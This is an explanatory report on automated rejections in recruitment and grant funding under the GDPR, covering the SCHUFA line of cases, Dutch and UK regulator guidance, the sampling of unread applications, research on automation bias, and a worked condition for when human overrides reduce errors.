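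Official figures probably understate how common such rejections are. According to ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported automated decision-making in 2024. The assessment notes that many organisations classify their systems as decision support, and infers that true prevalence is low because people remain involved. The recruitment study, from the same month, suggests that many of those classifications are wrong. The assessment also cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said that they check its outputs, but that figure could include employers that review only the candidates rated green.

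By contrast, a survey of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, found that 37% automated rejections entirely, according to the ICO. The two surveys differed in their respondents and questions, so the true figure for hiring remains uncertain.

So far the ICO has relied on persuasion. In *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the news release that accompanied the study, it called on businesses to review their use of automated decisions in recruitment. It also wrote to 16 organisations that it believed were making such decisions, and they have since committed to improving their practices, according to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*.

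### When a score is already the decision

An organisation might reply that ranking is only preparation, and that the decision comes later, when a manager approves the rejections. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 7 December 2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that supplies lenders with scores predicting whether people will repay. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman known as OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only informed its clients, who made the decisions.

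The Court split Article 22 into three conditions, concerning the decision, the automation and the significance of the effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score. No one disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. As for the effects, the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court therefore held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

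The CJEU's main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain the score because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. Such scoring is therefore unlawful in the EU unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), explains that the German court still had to check whether German law contained a valid exception.

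The judgment applies most directly to recruitment platforms that score candidates for employers, because the platform, the employer and the candidate are in the same positions as SCHUFA, the bank and OQ. If the employer draws strongly on the score, the platform may be making the decision. An organisation that runs its own tool doesn't create the same gap, but it can hardly call its ranking preparatory if nobody reads the low-ranked files. At the fund, a rank below 200 always leads to refusal, whereas in SCHUFA a low score led to refusal in "almost all" cases.

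The judgment is harder to apply to applications above the cut-off, because a careful loan officer's decisions may match an accurate score as closely as those of an officer who simply obeys it. The Court relied on the German court's findings about the role of the score, so it did not have to say how to distinguish the two officers.

### Rulings since SCHUFA

In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), LG Bayreuth, a German regional court, made it easier to prove that a lender relied on a score. If a business pays for a credit agency's services, the court presumes that the score decisively influenced its decision, unless there is evidence to the contrary. This presumption could decide many cases. Other courts need not adopt it, but an employer that pays for ranking software would find it awkward to argue that the ranks made little difference.

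Timing can also be good evidence that no one opened an application. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes an energy supplier that confirmed an Austrian customer's online application and then rejected it, all within about a minute. Austria's data protection authority reconstructed the process and found that no human took part in the rejection. In September 2025 it prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and supplying scores on the customer for automated decisions without the customer's consent.

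Other rulings concern what applicants can find out. On 27 February 2025 the EU Court decided *CK v Dun & Bradstreet* (C-203/22), which A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* describes as clarifying people's right to information about automated decisions. The Court also reaffirmed its SCHUFA ruling, as NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* notes. On 19 November 2025 the administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled that SCHUFA had to explain the factors and weights behind one consumer's score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. An explanation like this could help a low-ranked applicant spot a mistake in their own data. It would explain a rank less well than a score, because a rank also depends on the other applications, which the applicant can't see.

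An Austrian case shows how an organisation can sort everyone and still satisfy the SCHUFA test. Austria's employment service developed a tool to estimate each job seeker's chances of finding work and put them in a high, medium or low group. The Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), waited for the SCHUFA judgment before ruling. It held that such profiling is a decision if it decisively guides what happens next, and sent the case back for a fresh review. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the Federal Administrative Court found the tool lawful on 1 September 2025.

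PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* gives the reasons for the ruling. An adviser interviewed every job seeker before assessing their prospects, and had the authority, and in some cases the duty, to depart from the tool's value. The software could not overwrite an adviser's correction. People in the low group could not use the expensive specialised training, though they could use 90–95% of the support measures. But people in every group were interviewed, whereas the fund's 800 applicants get no human attention.

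The data protection authority had objected that advisers would tend to adopt the tool's classification anyway. The court saw no sign of this, given the instructions and monitoring. Those measures make independent judgment more likely, but they don't prove that advisers exercised it. The legal test has not changed, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) restated it on 11 June 2026.

### The Dutch advice on selecting files for a check

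Most of these cases concern scores that led to a refusal. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) instead covers software that selects which files a person will read. The Dutch state secretary for taxation had asked for advice on tools that select tax returns and benefit claims for manual checks. In the tax system, software applies selection rules to every return. One rule might pick out first-time homeowners because they often make mistakes. An official may then check the selected returns, while the rest go straight to an automatic tax assessment.

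The authority considers the selection a decision under Article 22, even though it isn't a formal decision in Dutch administrative law. It counts any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual as a decision, because otherwise a computer could cause people serious harm without triggering the article's protection. The selection is also profiling, because the rule applies a general assumption to someone without establishing that it is true of them. The people the software passes over are profiled too. If a tool marks 1% of applications as risky, it has also profiled the other 99% as low risk.

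"Decision" and "profiling" are defined so broadly that most selection tools would fall under the rule without its third condition, that the effects must be significant. An ordinary check usually doesn't meet that condition. According to the authority, the extra time and effort, the questions, the later assessment and even a full inspection of a self-employed person's books are not significant effects, alone or together. Neither is a greater chance that an official will discover an error. Anyone who applies for money can expect a check, and a correct assessment afterwards gives them only what everyone in their situation receives under the law.

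The authority lists several circumstances in which selection does become significant:

- The same person faces a full check year after year because of the selection rules.
- Certain groups have a persistently and substantially higher chance of corrections and investigations.
- The organisation automatically stores the risk label or shares it with others, who may act on it.
- The selection alone triggers something intrusive, such as an unannounced home visit.

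In these cases a person must intervene meaningfully before the effects occur, or the organisation needs specific legislation. The authority also expects organisations to keep checking for discrimination while a tool is in use, and to tell people about the selection no later than the final decision. The official who handles a selected return should know how the rule works and check whether its assumption holds for this taxpayer. DWP's staff couldn't make that kind of check for advances, because the model's role was hidden from them.

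The authority is also unconcerned about the tax returns that no official opens. The assessments of these returns are fully automated and have legal effects, but they are based on the taxpayer's own figures and other known facts, so the risk profile doesn't change the amount. The fund, by contrast, refuses unread applications solely because of their rank.

### Order, delay, scrutiny and exclusion

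By the same reasoning, one can judge any ranking by what happens to an applicant because of their rank before anyone has assessed the file.

An AI ranking sometimes has no significant effect. If a university department reads all 300 applications for a course before it makes any offers, the rank determines only whether staff read a file on Monday or on Friday. The order matters more if the department makes offers as it reads, because the course may be full by Friday, and the reading order will then have acted as a cut-off.

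Delay is harder to judge. A researcher can usually wait another week for news of a grant, but a tenant who has applied for an emergency payment may be evicted in that week. The ICO's draft guidance recognises that one type of decision can affect some people significantly and others hardly at all. As Inside Privacy explains, an organisation that can't confidently tell the two groups apart should give everyone the safeguards. A council that ranks applications for emergency payments could do this, or it could decide every application so quickly that being ranked last does no harm.

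Extra scrutiny is normally acceptable under the Dutch approach if it means answering a few questions. But some applicants who are told to provide original documents will give up because they can't easily produce them. The council will record these cases as withdrawals, and no one will count them as refusals. Anyone who monitors such a tool should therefore compare how many people drop out in the high-risk and low-risk groups.

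Exclusion is the clearest case, and the GDPR's preamble mentions e-recruiting without human intervention. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers whether this kind of decision could significantly affect people, not whether it did so in a particular case. On that view, it doesn't matter if 780 of a fund's 800 unread applicants would have been refused after a full reading anyway. That seems right, since the fund can't tell which 20 applicants it has harmed without reading the files.

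### The missing evidence below the cut-off

The 20 wrongly low-ranked applications make up 2.5% of the 800 that nobody reads. They cannot appear in the override records, because reviewers can only override recommendations they have looked at. If 60 deserving applications were below the cut-off instead of 20, the log for the top 200 would be exactly the same, but the tool's recall would be 57% instead of 80%. The results of funded projects would not reveal the difference either, because the fund never sees what the refused applicants would have done with the money.

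The only way to find out is to read some of the rejected applications. If the fund draws *n* of them at random, the chance that at least one is wrongly low-ranked is about 1 − 0.975^*n*, where 0.975 is the chance that a single draw was correctly rejected.

| Rejected applications read | Chance of finding at least one deserving | Deserving applications found, on average | Deserving applications still unread, on average |
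|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 1.25 | 18.75 |
| 120 | 95% | 3 | 17 |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 10 | 10 |

The formula is approximate because the fund would not draw the same application twice. The exact chances are slightly higher, at 73% for 50 applications and 96% for 120.

The fund can also use a sample to estimate the number of mistakes, though not very precisely. If it reads 120 files and finds 3 deserving ones, its best estimate is 20 among the 800. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 7%, or roughly 4 to 57 applications, so the tool's recall could be anywhere from about 58% to 95%. Even if the sample contains no deserving applications, there could still be as many as 20 among the 800, so managers shouldn't treat a clean sample as proof that the cut-off is safe.

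Sampling is even less informative about small groups. Suppose 40 of the 800 applicants have qualifications from abroad and the tool misreads most of them. A sample of 120 would include only about six of these applicants. The fund would have to sample them separately to get a reliable figure.

Sampling also leaves the applications outside the sample unreviewed, which is why regulators who require human involvement in each decision don't accept spot checks as a substitute. After reading 120 files, the fund has given those applicants a human assessment and can correct three mistakes on average, but the other 680 applicants still haven't had one. The estimate from the sample may persuade the fund to change the tool or move the cut-off, but this year's unread applicants will benefit only if the fund reopens their files.

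### Ways to deal with the unread applications

The most complete remedy is to read every application. The fund has 100 hours, enough to read 200 applications at half an hour each, but reading all 1,000 at that pace would take 500 hours. Spreading the 100 hours over all 1,000 would leave six minutes for each, so the fund may end up rushing every review instead of leaving 800 applications unread. A shorter first-stage form would help if six minutes is enough to assess it. Clear eligibility rules, such as a minimum qualification, would also help, because software can apply them without estimating anyone's merit.

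A reviewer could also read the applications just below the cut-off. If 10 of the 20 deserving applications are between ranks 201 and 300, reading that band will recover all 10, while 100 random draws from the 800 would recover two or three. This is a good use of limited time if the tool's mistakes are mostly small. It will miss the applicant who typed £400,000 instead of £40,000 and ended up at rank 950. It is also a poor way to estimate the total number of mistakes. A fund that found 10 deserving applications in this band and assumed the same rate across all 800 would estimate 80 mistakes, four times the true number.

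Software can help find some of the bigger mistakes. In its advice on taxes and benefits, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens argues that government systems should look for signs of errors that harm the citizen as well as those that harm the state. The fund could similarly send an application of any rank to a reader if the total doesn't match the itemised costs or the software couldn't open an attachment. These checks would cost little, but they would catch only the kinds of mistake that someone had anticipated.

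Random draws are useful because they don't depend on anyone guessing where the mistakes are. They also provide cases for retraining that the tool did not choose, as DWP's control group does. Without extra staff, however, the fund would have to read fewer of the high-ranked applications. If deserving applications are evenly spread between ranks 101 and 200, skipping 20 applications in that range would lose two deserving ones on average, while 20 random draws from below the cut-off would recover half of one. The fund would therefore lose a net one or two good projects a year to learn about its mistakes. That may be worth it for a new tool, but 20 draws would give only a very rough estimate, so the fund would have to combine several years' results.

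Finally, the fund could openly treat the 800 refusals as solely automated. In the UK it would then have to give applicants the four safeguards, including human intervention for anyone who asks. If 80 of the 800 asked, including 10 of the 20 deserving applicants, reviewers would find one deserving application in every eight they read, compared with one in 40 in a random sample. These numbers are invented, and the actual result would depend on who asks. Confident applicants may challenge a refusal more readily than deserving ones, and applicants can't easily judge whether a score was wrong without knowing what went into it. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO expects employers to tell candidates when they use automation, how accurate the tool is and what safeguards are available, without revealing so much that candidates can game the system.

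In the EU, a fund or employer needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 before it can choose this route, and offering safeguards is not enough. In either jurisdiction, the right to a human review is of little use if nothing is left to award, so the fund would have to hold back some of its money, and an employer some of its interview places, until applicants have had time to challenge their refusals.

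## Automation bias: why reviewers accept wrong recommendations

Reviewers at the fund open the 200 applications above the cut-off, so they can correct the 40 that the tool gets wrong. They will leave some of those mistakes uncorrected because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too readily. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits, then in hospitals, and more recently among people who handle CVs and questions about benefits.

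### Errors of commission and omission

A reviewer who acts on wrong advice makes an error of commission, for example by following the tool's recommendation to refuse the applicant who typed £400,000 instead of £40,000.

In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. A DWP case manager who relies on the red markings and no longer checks the other messages for urgency will miss every urgent message that the tool fails to flag.

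### Complacency, anchoring and justified trust

Automation bias overlaps with complacency, a loss of attention that sets in when a system has worked well for some time. Complacency does no harm until the system fails, so a complacent reviewer with a good tool may go for months without making a mistake.

Anchoring is the pull of the first figure a person sees. It doesn't require a machine, since a colleague's pencilled mark of 62 will draw a second marker towards 62. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe the usual way to measure it when the figure is a piece of advice. If *I* is a person's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final judgement, the weight of advice is

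*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. A reviewer who would have given an application 50 marks but settles on 65 after seeing the tool's 80 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. That can be reasonable, because if the reviewer and the tool are about equally accurate and make different mistakes, the average of their marks will tend to be better than either. Most people give advice less weight than 0.5, with an average of about 0.3.

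A reviewer may also follow a tool because good evidence shows it is usually right. The fund's tool gets 80% of its recommendations right. A reviewer who would get only 70% right working alone would do better to accept every recommendation than to ignore them all. This reviewer would still accept all 40 wrong recommendations, and the result would look just like automation bias to the 10 deserving applicants affected. Whether the trust was justified depends on what other evidence the reviewer could easily have used. The tool's good average record does not justify ignoring a more reliable source that was readily available.

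Agreement with the tool is poor evidence of why a reviewer agreed. A reviewer who confirms a refusal may have reached the same view independently, trusted a tool they knew to be good, skimmed the file because nothing had gone wrong lately, or read carefully with the tool's low mark already in mind. To detect automation bias, researchers need cases in which the advice is wrong and a measure of what people would have done without it.

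### The flight simulator experiment

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed certain points on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but that the instruments were always right.

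*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a test with 100 events over eight flights. An automated aid failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students without the aid missed 3% of the unannounced events, while students with it missed 41%. Students with the aid followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one of them never followed a wrong instruction, and almost a quarter followed all six.

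The aided group nevertheless did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for the unaided group. Aided students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, about two fewer on the events it failed to announce, and about four fewer on those where its instruction was wrong. The higher total may justify keeping the aid, but it does not show that the aided students' remaining mistakes were concentrated where the aid had failed. In an application process, those mistakes would fall on the people whom the tool had already misjudged.

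The students estimated that the aid gave the right instruction about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They relied on it even though they believed it made mistakes, so warning reviewers that a tool is fallible may do little to protect applicants.

### Why people stop checking

The simplest explanation for why reviewers accept wrong recommendations is that checking takes effort. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) quotes Skitka and colleagues as writing that most people "will take the road of least cognitive effort". On this account, people who follow a wrong instruction never looked at the evidence against it. The alternative is that they look at the evidence but discount it because the computer disagrees.

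Skitka tried to separate the two explanations with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, and before each one the researchers stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were. The students generally chose the more reliable source, and on average they did not prefer the computer. Another 69 students showed no preference in a similar scenario about a car. Since people who had both readings in front of them did not favour the machine, Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably failed to check the instruments.

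If the same were true of reviewers, getting them to open the file would solve most of the problem. But the evidence in the scenarios was unusually easy to use, with two short readings and an exact reliability for each. A research plan is much harder to interpret. A reviewer can read every page and still be unsure whether the plan is any good, and may then defer to the tool's low score.

People may also defer to a computer because they think it knows more than they do. The EDPS expects this especially when a system works with complex or specialised data that its operators feel unqualified to question. A grants officer might assume that a score reflects a pattern in thousands of past projects that nobody could see in a single file. Sometimes it does, which makes the score hard to dispute. The EDPS also mentions operators who don't override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns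 out to be right. These operators may already have noticed the mistake, so teaching them to spot mistakes would not help.

Reviewers may also accept wrong recommendations because they feel less responsible for the decision. People tend to make less effort when they share a task, and Aviation Today reports Skitka's view that they treat a computer as one of the team. In the simulator, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. The correlation with errors of commission was strong (0.66), but it comes from a questionnaire that 39 students filled in afterwards, so some may have described the aid as responsible only to explain mistakes they had already made.

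A further experiment with the simulator fits this explanation less well. Skitka compared 48 students who flew alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in errors. The pairs should have made more errors if sharing a task makes people careless, and fewer if a second person catches what the first one misses. The second student wasn't an ideal check, because they also had multiplication problems to do, but second reviewers in a busy office have other work too. An organisation that requires two signatures shouldn't assume that the second reviewer will catch the tool's mistakes.

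Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied accountability among professional pilots in simulated flights. Making pilots accountable for their performance as part of the experiment had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, in which case an employer can't get the same result by telling reviewers they are responsible for their decisions.

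Finally, a recommendation can affect what people look for in the evidence. A reviewer who already expects to refuse a candidate may see a change of career as a lack of commitment, while a reviewer who sees a high score on the screen may see the same change as useful breadth. Mosier and colleagues found that when the pilots described how they had made their decisions, they tended to remember cues they would have expected but that had not been there. The pilots may have imagined these cues at the time or only when they explained their decisions. In either case, a reviewer can give sincere reasons for a decision that include evidence the file does not contain. This is a problem for regulators who want organisations to record how a human was involved, because an honest note may still be wrong about what the reviewer saw.

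### Radiologists and pathologists

Doctors, unlike students in a simulator, can check a machine's advice against their professional knowledge. Two medical studies show how experts respond when the advice is wrong, though neither involved applications.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed an AI system had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

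| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a manager who looked only at those cases would have seen no benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were about twice as accurate as the others. But they still got more than half of these images wrong, and the group included only five radiologists.

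These figures probably overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. Every image came with a suggestion, so the figures compare wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice. If the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 60% of the time without suggestions, for instance, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. The 10 correct suggestions at the start may also have encouraged them to trust the system, although many real tools start with a good record too.

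Rosbach and colleagues compared experts' judgements with and without AI. Their 28 participants, 25 of them qualified pathologists, estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they repeated the task with estimates from a working AI system on the screen. One kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an answer as correct if it was on the right side of 25%.

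In 67 of the 560 AI-supported assessments, the expert had first disagreed with the AI about which side of the cut-off the image was on, but now agreed. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these assessments and introduced one in the other 38, about 7% of all 560. Yet the AI made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. Without a time limit, for example, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Similarly, a fund's scores could become more accurate on average while more applications end up on the wrong side of its cut-off.

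The study also shows how anchoring can produce automation bias. The experts' final estimates were close to a weighted average, with a weight of 0.55 on their own earlier estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. If an expert correctly estimates that an image contains 20% tumour cells and then sees an AI estimate of 40%, these weights would give a final estimate of about 29%. The expert may feel that they sensibly corrected the AI's figure, but their estimate is now above 25% when the true figure is below it.

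The experts partly resisted bad advice, giving the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of this gap may arise because someone whose first estimate was far off would probably have come closer the second time even without the AI's advice. Still, a weight of 0.30 on the worse estimate is enough to change some decisions.

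For half the images in each round, the experts had only 10 seconds per image. They changed a right answer to a wrong one equally often with and without the limit, in 19 of 280 assessments each. Those wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases, that difference could be chance. There is better evidence that the experts relied more on the AI when hurried, since the weight they gave it rose from 0.41 to 0.48. The researchers acknowledge that pathologists might respond differently to a long queue of files than to a countdown on each image.

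The 7% figure is a share of all the AI-supported assessments, including those in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. At the fund, 7% of 200 reviews would be 14 decisions, which is more than a third of the 40 wrong recommendations. A tool that was wrong only 5% of the time couldn't produce a rate of 7%. The figure may also include some answers that would have changed without any AI, because nobody in the study repeated the task unaided.

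### Caseworkers and CV screeners

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for applications. Between May and July 2025, the researchers tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but don't decide the applications. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about clients and the rules for SNAP, the US food benefit. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, and the answer depended on the client's age and disability.

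Of the 125 caseworkers, 31 worked alone and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers had prepared a correct and an incorrect suggestion for each question so they could set the chatbot's accuracy, which ranged from 53% to 100%. Caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of the answers right. Those with the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53–73% of the time, scored 57%, and those with the most accurate ones scored 76%.

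Even a poor chatbot helped caseworkers on average, as the aid in the flight simulator had helped its users, because the questions were hard and many suggestions were still correct. The harm again came from wrong suggestions. On easy questions, which caseworkers without a chatbot answered best, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by two-thirds. This is worrying because a competent reviewer should be most likely to catch these mistakes.

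The researchers asked participants not to use other tools, so caseworkers who doubted a suggestion could check it only against their own memory, whereas in ordinary work they could have looked up the rule. Participants also said that only about half the questions resembled situations they dealt with day to day. Both conditions probably made them depend on the chatbot more than they would on the job. Yet they also rejected a good deal of correct advice, which is closer to algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a machine's recommendation even when it is more accurate, than to automation bias.

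People who screen CVs can be misled just as easily. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people evaluate job candidates with simulated AI models that preferred some candidates because of their race. Without advice, the participants' choices showed little bias, according to University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025). When the advice was severely biased, they followed it about 90% of the time. Wilson and colleagues found that, as with the students in the simulator, the advice in some circumstances still influenced people who considered it low in quality or unimportant.

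The researchers used AI-written CVs because real hiring data is very difficult to obtain, so no candidate gained or lost a job through the study. A recruiter who has to work with the person they choose has more reason to look closely, but one who only passes candidates on to the next stage may never learn what became of them.

### Do experts behave like paid volunteers?

Study participants with nothing at stake may accept advice just to finish quickly. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) argue in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that this explains much of the evidence for automation bias. They reviewed studies of explainable AI, which gives people reasons or evidence for its output. Nine of the studies found automation bias and four did not.

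Five of the studies that found it used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short tasks. They did things like predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, which they knew little about and had no stake in. Another two studies recruited people with relevant training, such as medical students, but gave them work unlike their own. Three tested experts on tasks that matched their jobs, and these found much weaker evidence of automation bias. All four studies that found none had also tested experts on suitable tasks. (The three groups of positive studies add up to 10, not nine, so the survey's counts are approximate.)

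On this evidence, motivated experts are harder to mislead than paid volunteers who want to finish quickly. But counting studies for and against is a crude method. Experts are expensive to recruit, so studies of them tend to be small and can easily miss a moderate effect. Describing the effect as "much weaker" also doesn't give its size, which anyone planning a review process would need.

The mammography study is hard to reconcile with the survey's explanation. Radiologists read mammograms for a living, and even the most experienced did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. Professional pilots have made similar mistakes on tasks they knew well. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, although they later said the warning alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire. In another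 simulation, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper checklists.

The professionals in these experiments may have taken less care than usual because no patient or passenger was in danger, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the pathologists also knew that no patient was involved and mostly stuck to their original answers. The type of task probably matters as well. Ziadeh and Knoche note that most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict something, which is harder than checking a fact. They also report that people rely more on AI when a case has many variables or the evidence is mixed. Deciding which grant applicants will do good work has all these features, particularly near the cut-off, while checking whether a claimant's rent matches the tenancy agreement has none.

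The comparison with paid volunteers may also be less reassuring than it seems. Volunteers accept advice too readily because checking it takes time and gains them nothing. A reviewer whose manager counts completed files and never looks at the decisions has the same incentive and, despite having expert knowledge, may behave more like a Mechanical Turk worker than like a radiologist with a patient waiting. Only 63% of the caseworkers studied by Gosciak and colleagues passed an attention check, but the researchers kept the others in the main analysis because caseworkers are often distracted in real life too.

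A trial in Colorado shows how to study trained staff under more realistic conditions. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) asked state officials who decide unemployment benefit claims to work through real past claims, some with a language model that suggested follow-up questions for the claimant or employer and some without it. The officials rated the system highly, but those who used it worked no better or faster than those who did not. The trial was not designed to measure automation bias, since the researchers did not plant wrong suggestions. It does show that officials' high ratings of a tool are weak evidence that they are right to rely on it. A similar trial that included some wrong suggestions could settle much of the argument about volunteers and experts.

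### The size of the effect for trained staff

Estimates of the effect differ greatly depending on whether they count all decisions or only those with wrong advice. The pathology result of 7% is a share of all decisions. It agrees with the 6–11% across several medical specialties that Rosbach and colleagues attribute to an earlier review by Goddard and colleagues (2012). These rates can't be applied to a tool with a different error rate. It is more useful to measure how often reviewers accept a recommendation when it is wrong.

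Suppose an experienced reviewer at the fund, working without the tool, would judge 30 of the 40 wrongly recommended applications correctly and 10 incorrectly. The lowest estimate comes from a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), also cited by Rosbach and colleagues, in which faulty advice made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. At that rate, the reviewer would make about 13 mistakes instead of 10. The very experienced radiologists were about 45% less accurate with wrong suggestions than with right ones. A similar loss would leave the reviewer with about 17 correct decisions and 23 mistakes, though this is probably too pessimistic because the radiologists' starting accuracy included the benefit of right advice.

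The evidence therefore suggests that experienced staff doing familiar work miss between a tenth and just under half of the corrections they would otherwise have made. At the fund, that would mean 3 to 13 extra mistakes among the 40. Newer staff, or staff applying rules they rarely use, could miss more. If the fund's reviewer did as badly as the caseworkers did on easy questions, only 10 of the 30 correct decisions would remain.

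## Whether reviewers override the right recommendations

Automation bias may lead reviewers to leave some of the fund's 40 wrong recommendations in place, but reviewers can also overturn right ones. Review makes decisions more accurate only if reviewers overturn wrong recommendations at a higher rate than right ones, and that rate must be much higher if the tool is good.

### The override condition

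Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* the share of the wrong ones that a reviewer overrides, and *f* the share of the right ones that the same reviewer overrides. Each decision is a yes or a no, so overriding a wrong recommendation corrects it and overriding a right one creates an error. Out of *N* recommendations, the reviewer removes *e* · *h* · *N* errors and adds (1 − *e*) · *f* · *N*. If every error costs the same, review reduces errors when

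*e* · *h* > (1 − *e*) · *f*

This is the same as requiring that more than half of the reviewer's overrides are corrections.

At the fund, the tool gets 40 of its 200 recommendations wrong, so *e* is 20%. Two invented reviewers show how the condition works.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden, out of 40 | 20 (*h* = 50%) | 10 (*h* = 25%) |
| Right recommendations overridden, out of 160 | 8 (*f* = 5%) | 16 (*f* = 10%) |
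| Total overrides | 28 | 26 |
| Errors left | 28 | 46 |

Reviewer A reduces the errors from 40 to 28. Reviewer B increases them to 46, so the fund would make fewer mistakes by accepting every recommendation without review. Yet the two override almost equally often (14% and 13% of cases), so a manager who saw only those rates could not tell which reviewer was helping.

Errors are rarely equally bad. Suppose all 10 of Reviewer B's corrections approved deserving projects that the tool would have refused, and all 16 new errors approved undeserving ones. The fund would then support 46 undeserving projects and refuse no deserving ones, whereas with the tool alone it would have supported 30 undeserving projects and refused 10 deserving ones. If refusing a deserving project is more than 1.6 times as bad as funding an undeserving one, Reviewer B is worth having, provided that the fund can afford 26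 more grants.

Dividing both sides of the condition by *e* · *f* shows that the reviewer is good enough only if *h* / *f* exceeds (1 − *e*) / *e*. This threshold rises quickly as the tool improves.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | *h* must exceed | If *h* is 50%, *f* must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 × *f* | 12.5% |
| 10% | 9 × *f* | 5.6% |
| 5% | 19 × *f* | 2.6% |
| 2% | 49 × *f* | 1.0% |

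Reviewer A is 10 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, but these overrides reduce the number of errors only if the tool is wrong more than about one time in 11. If the tool were wrong 2% of the time, 4 of 200 recommendations would be wrong. Reviewer A would correct 2 of these and override about 10 right ones, leaving about 12 errors instead of 4.

Reviewers who learn that a tool is nearly always right will probably disagree with it less. As the tool improves, its remaining errors may be easier to spot, such as a misread attachment, or harder, such as a research plan that only a specialist would fault. But reviewers who keep disagreeing as freely as before will do harm once the tool is good enough.

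### Reviewers who trust the tool too little

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to discount a machine's recommendation even when it is more accurate than the alternative. An averse reviewer overrides more recommendations, both good and bad, so *h* and *f* both rise. An accurate tool makes far more good recommendations than bad ones, so the reviewer has far more chances to introduce an error than to correct one.

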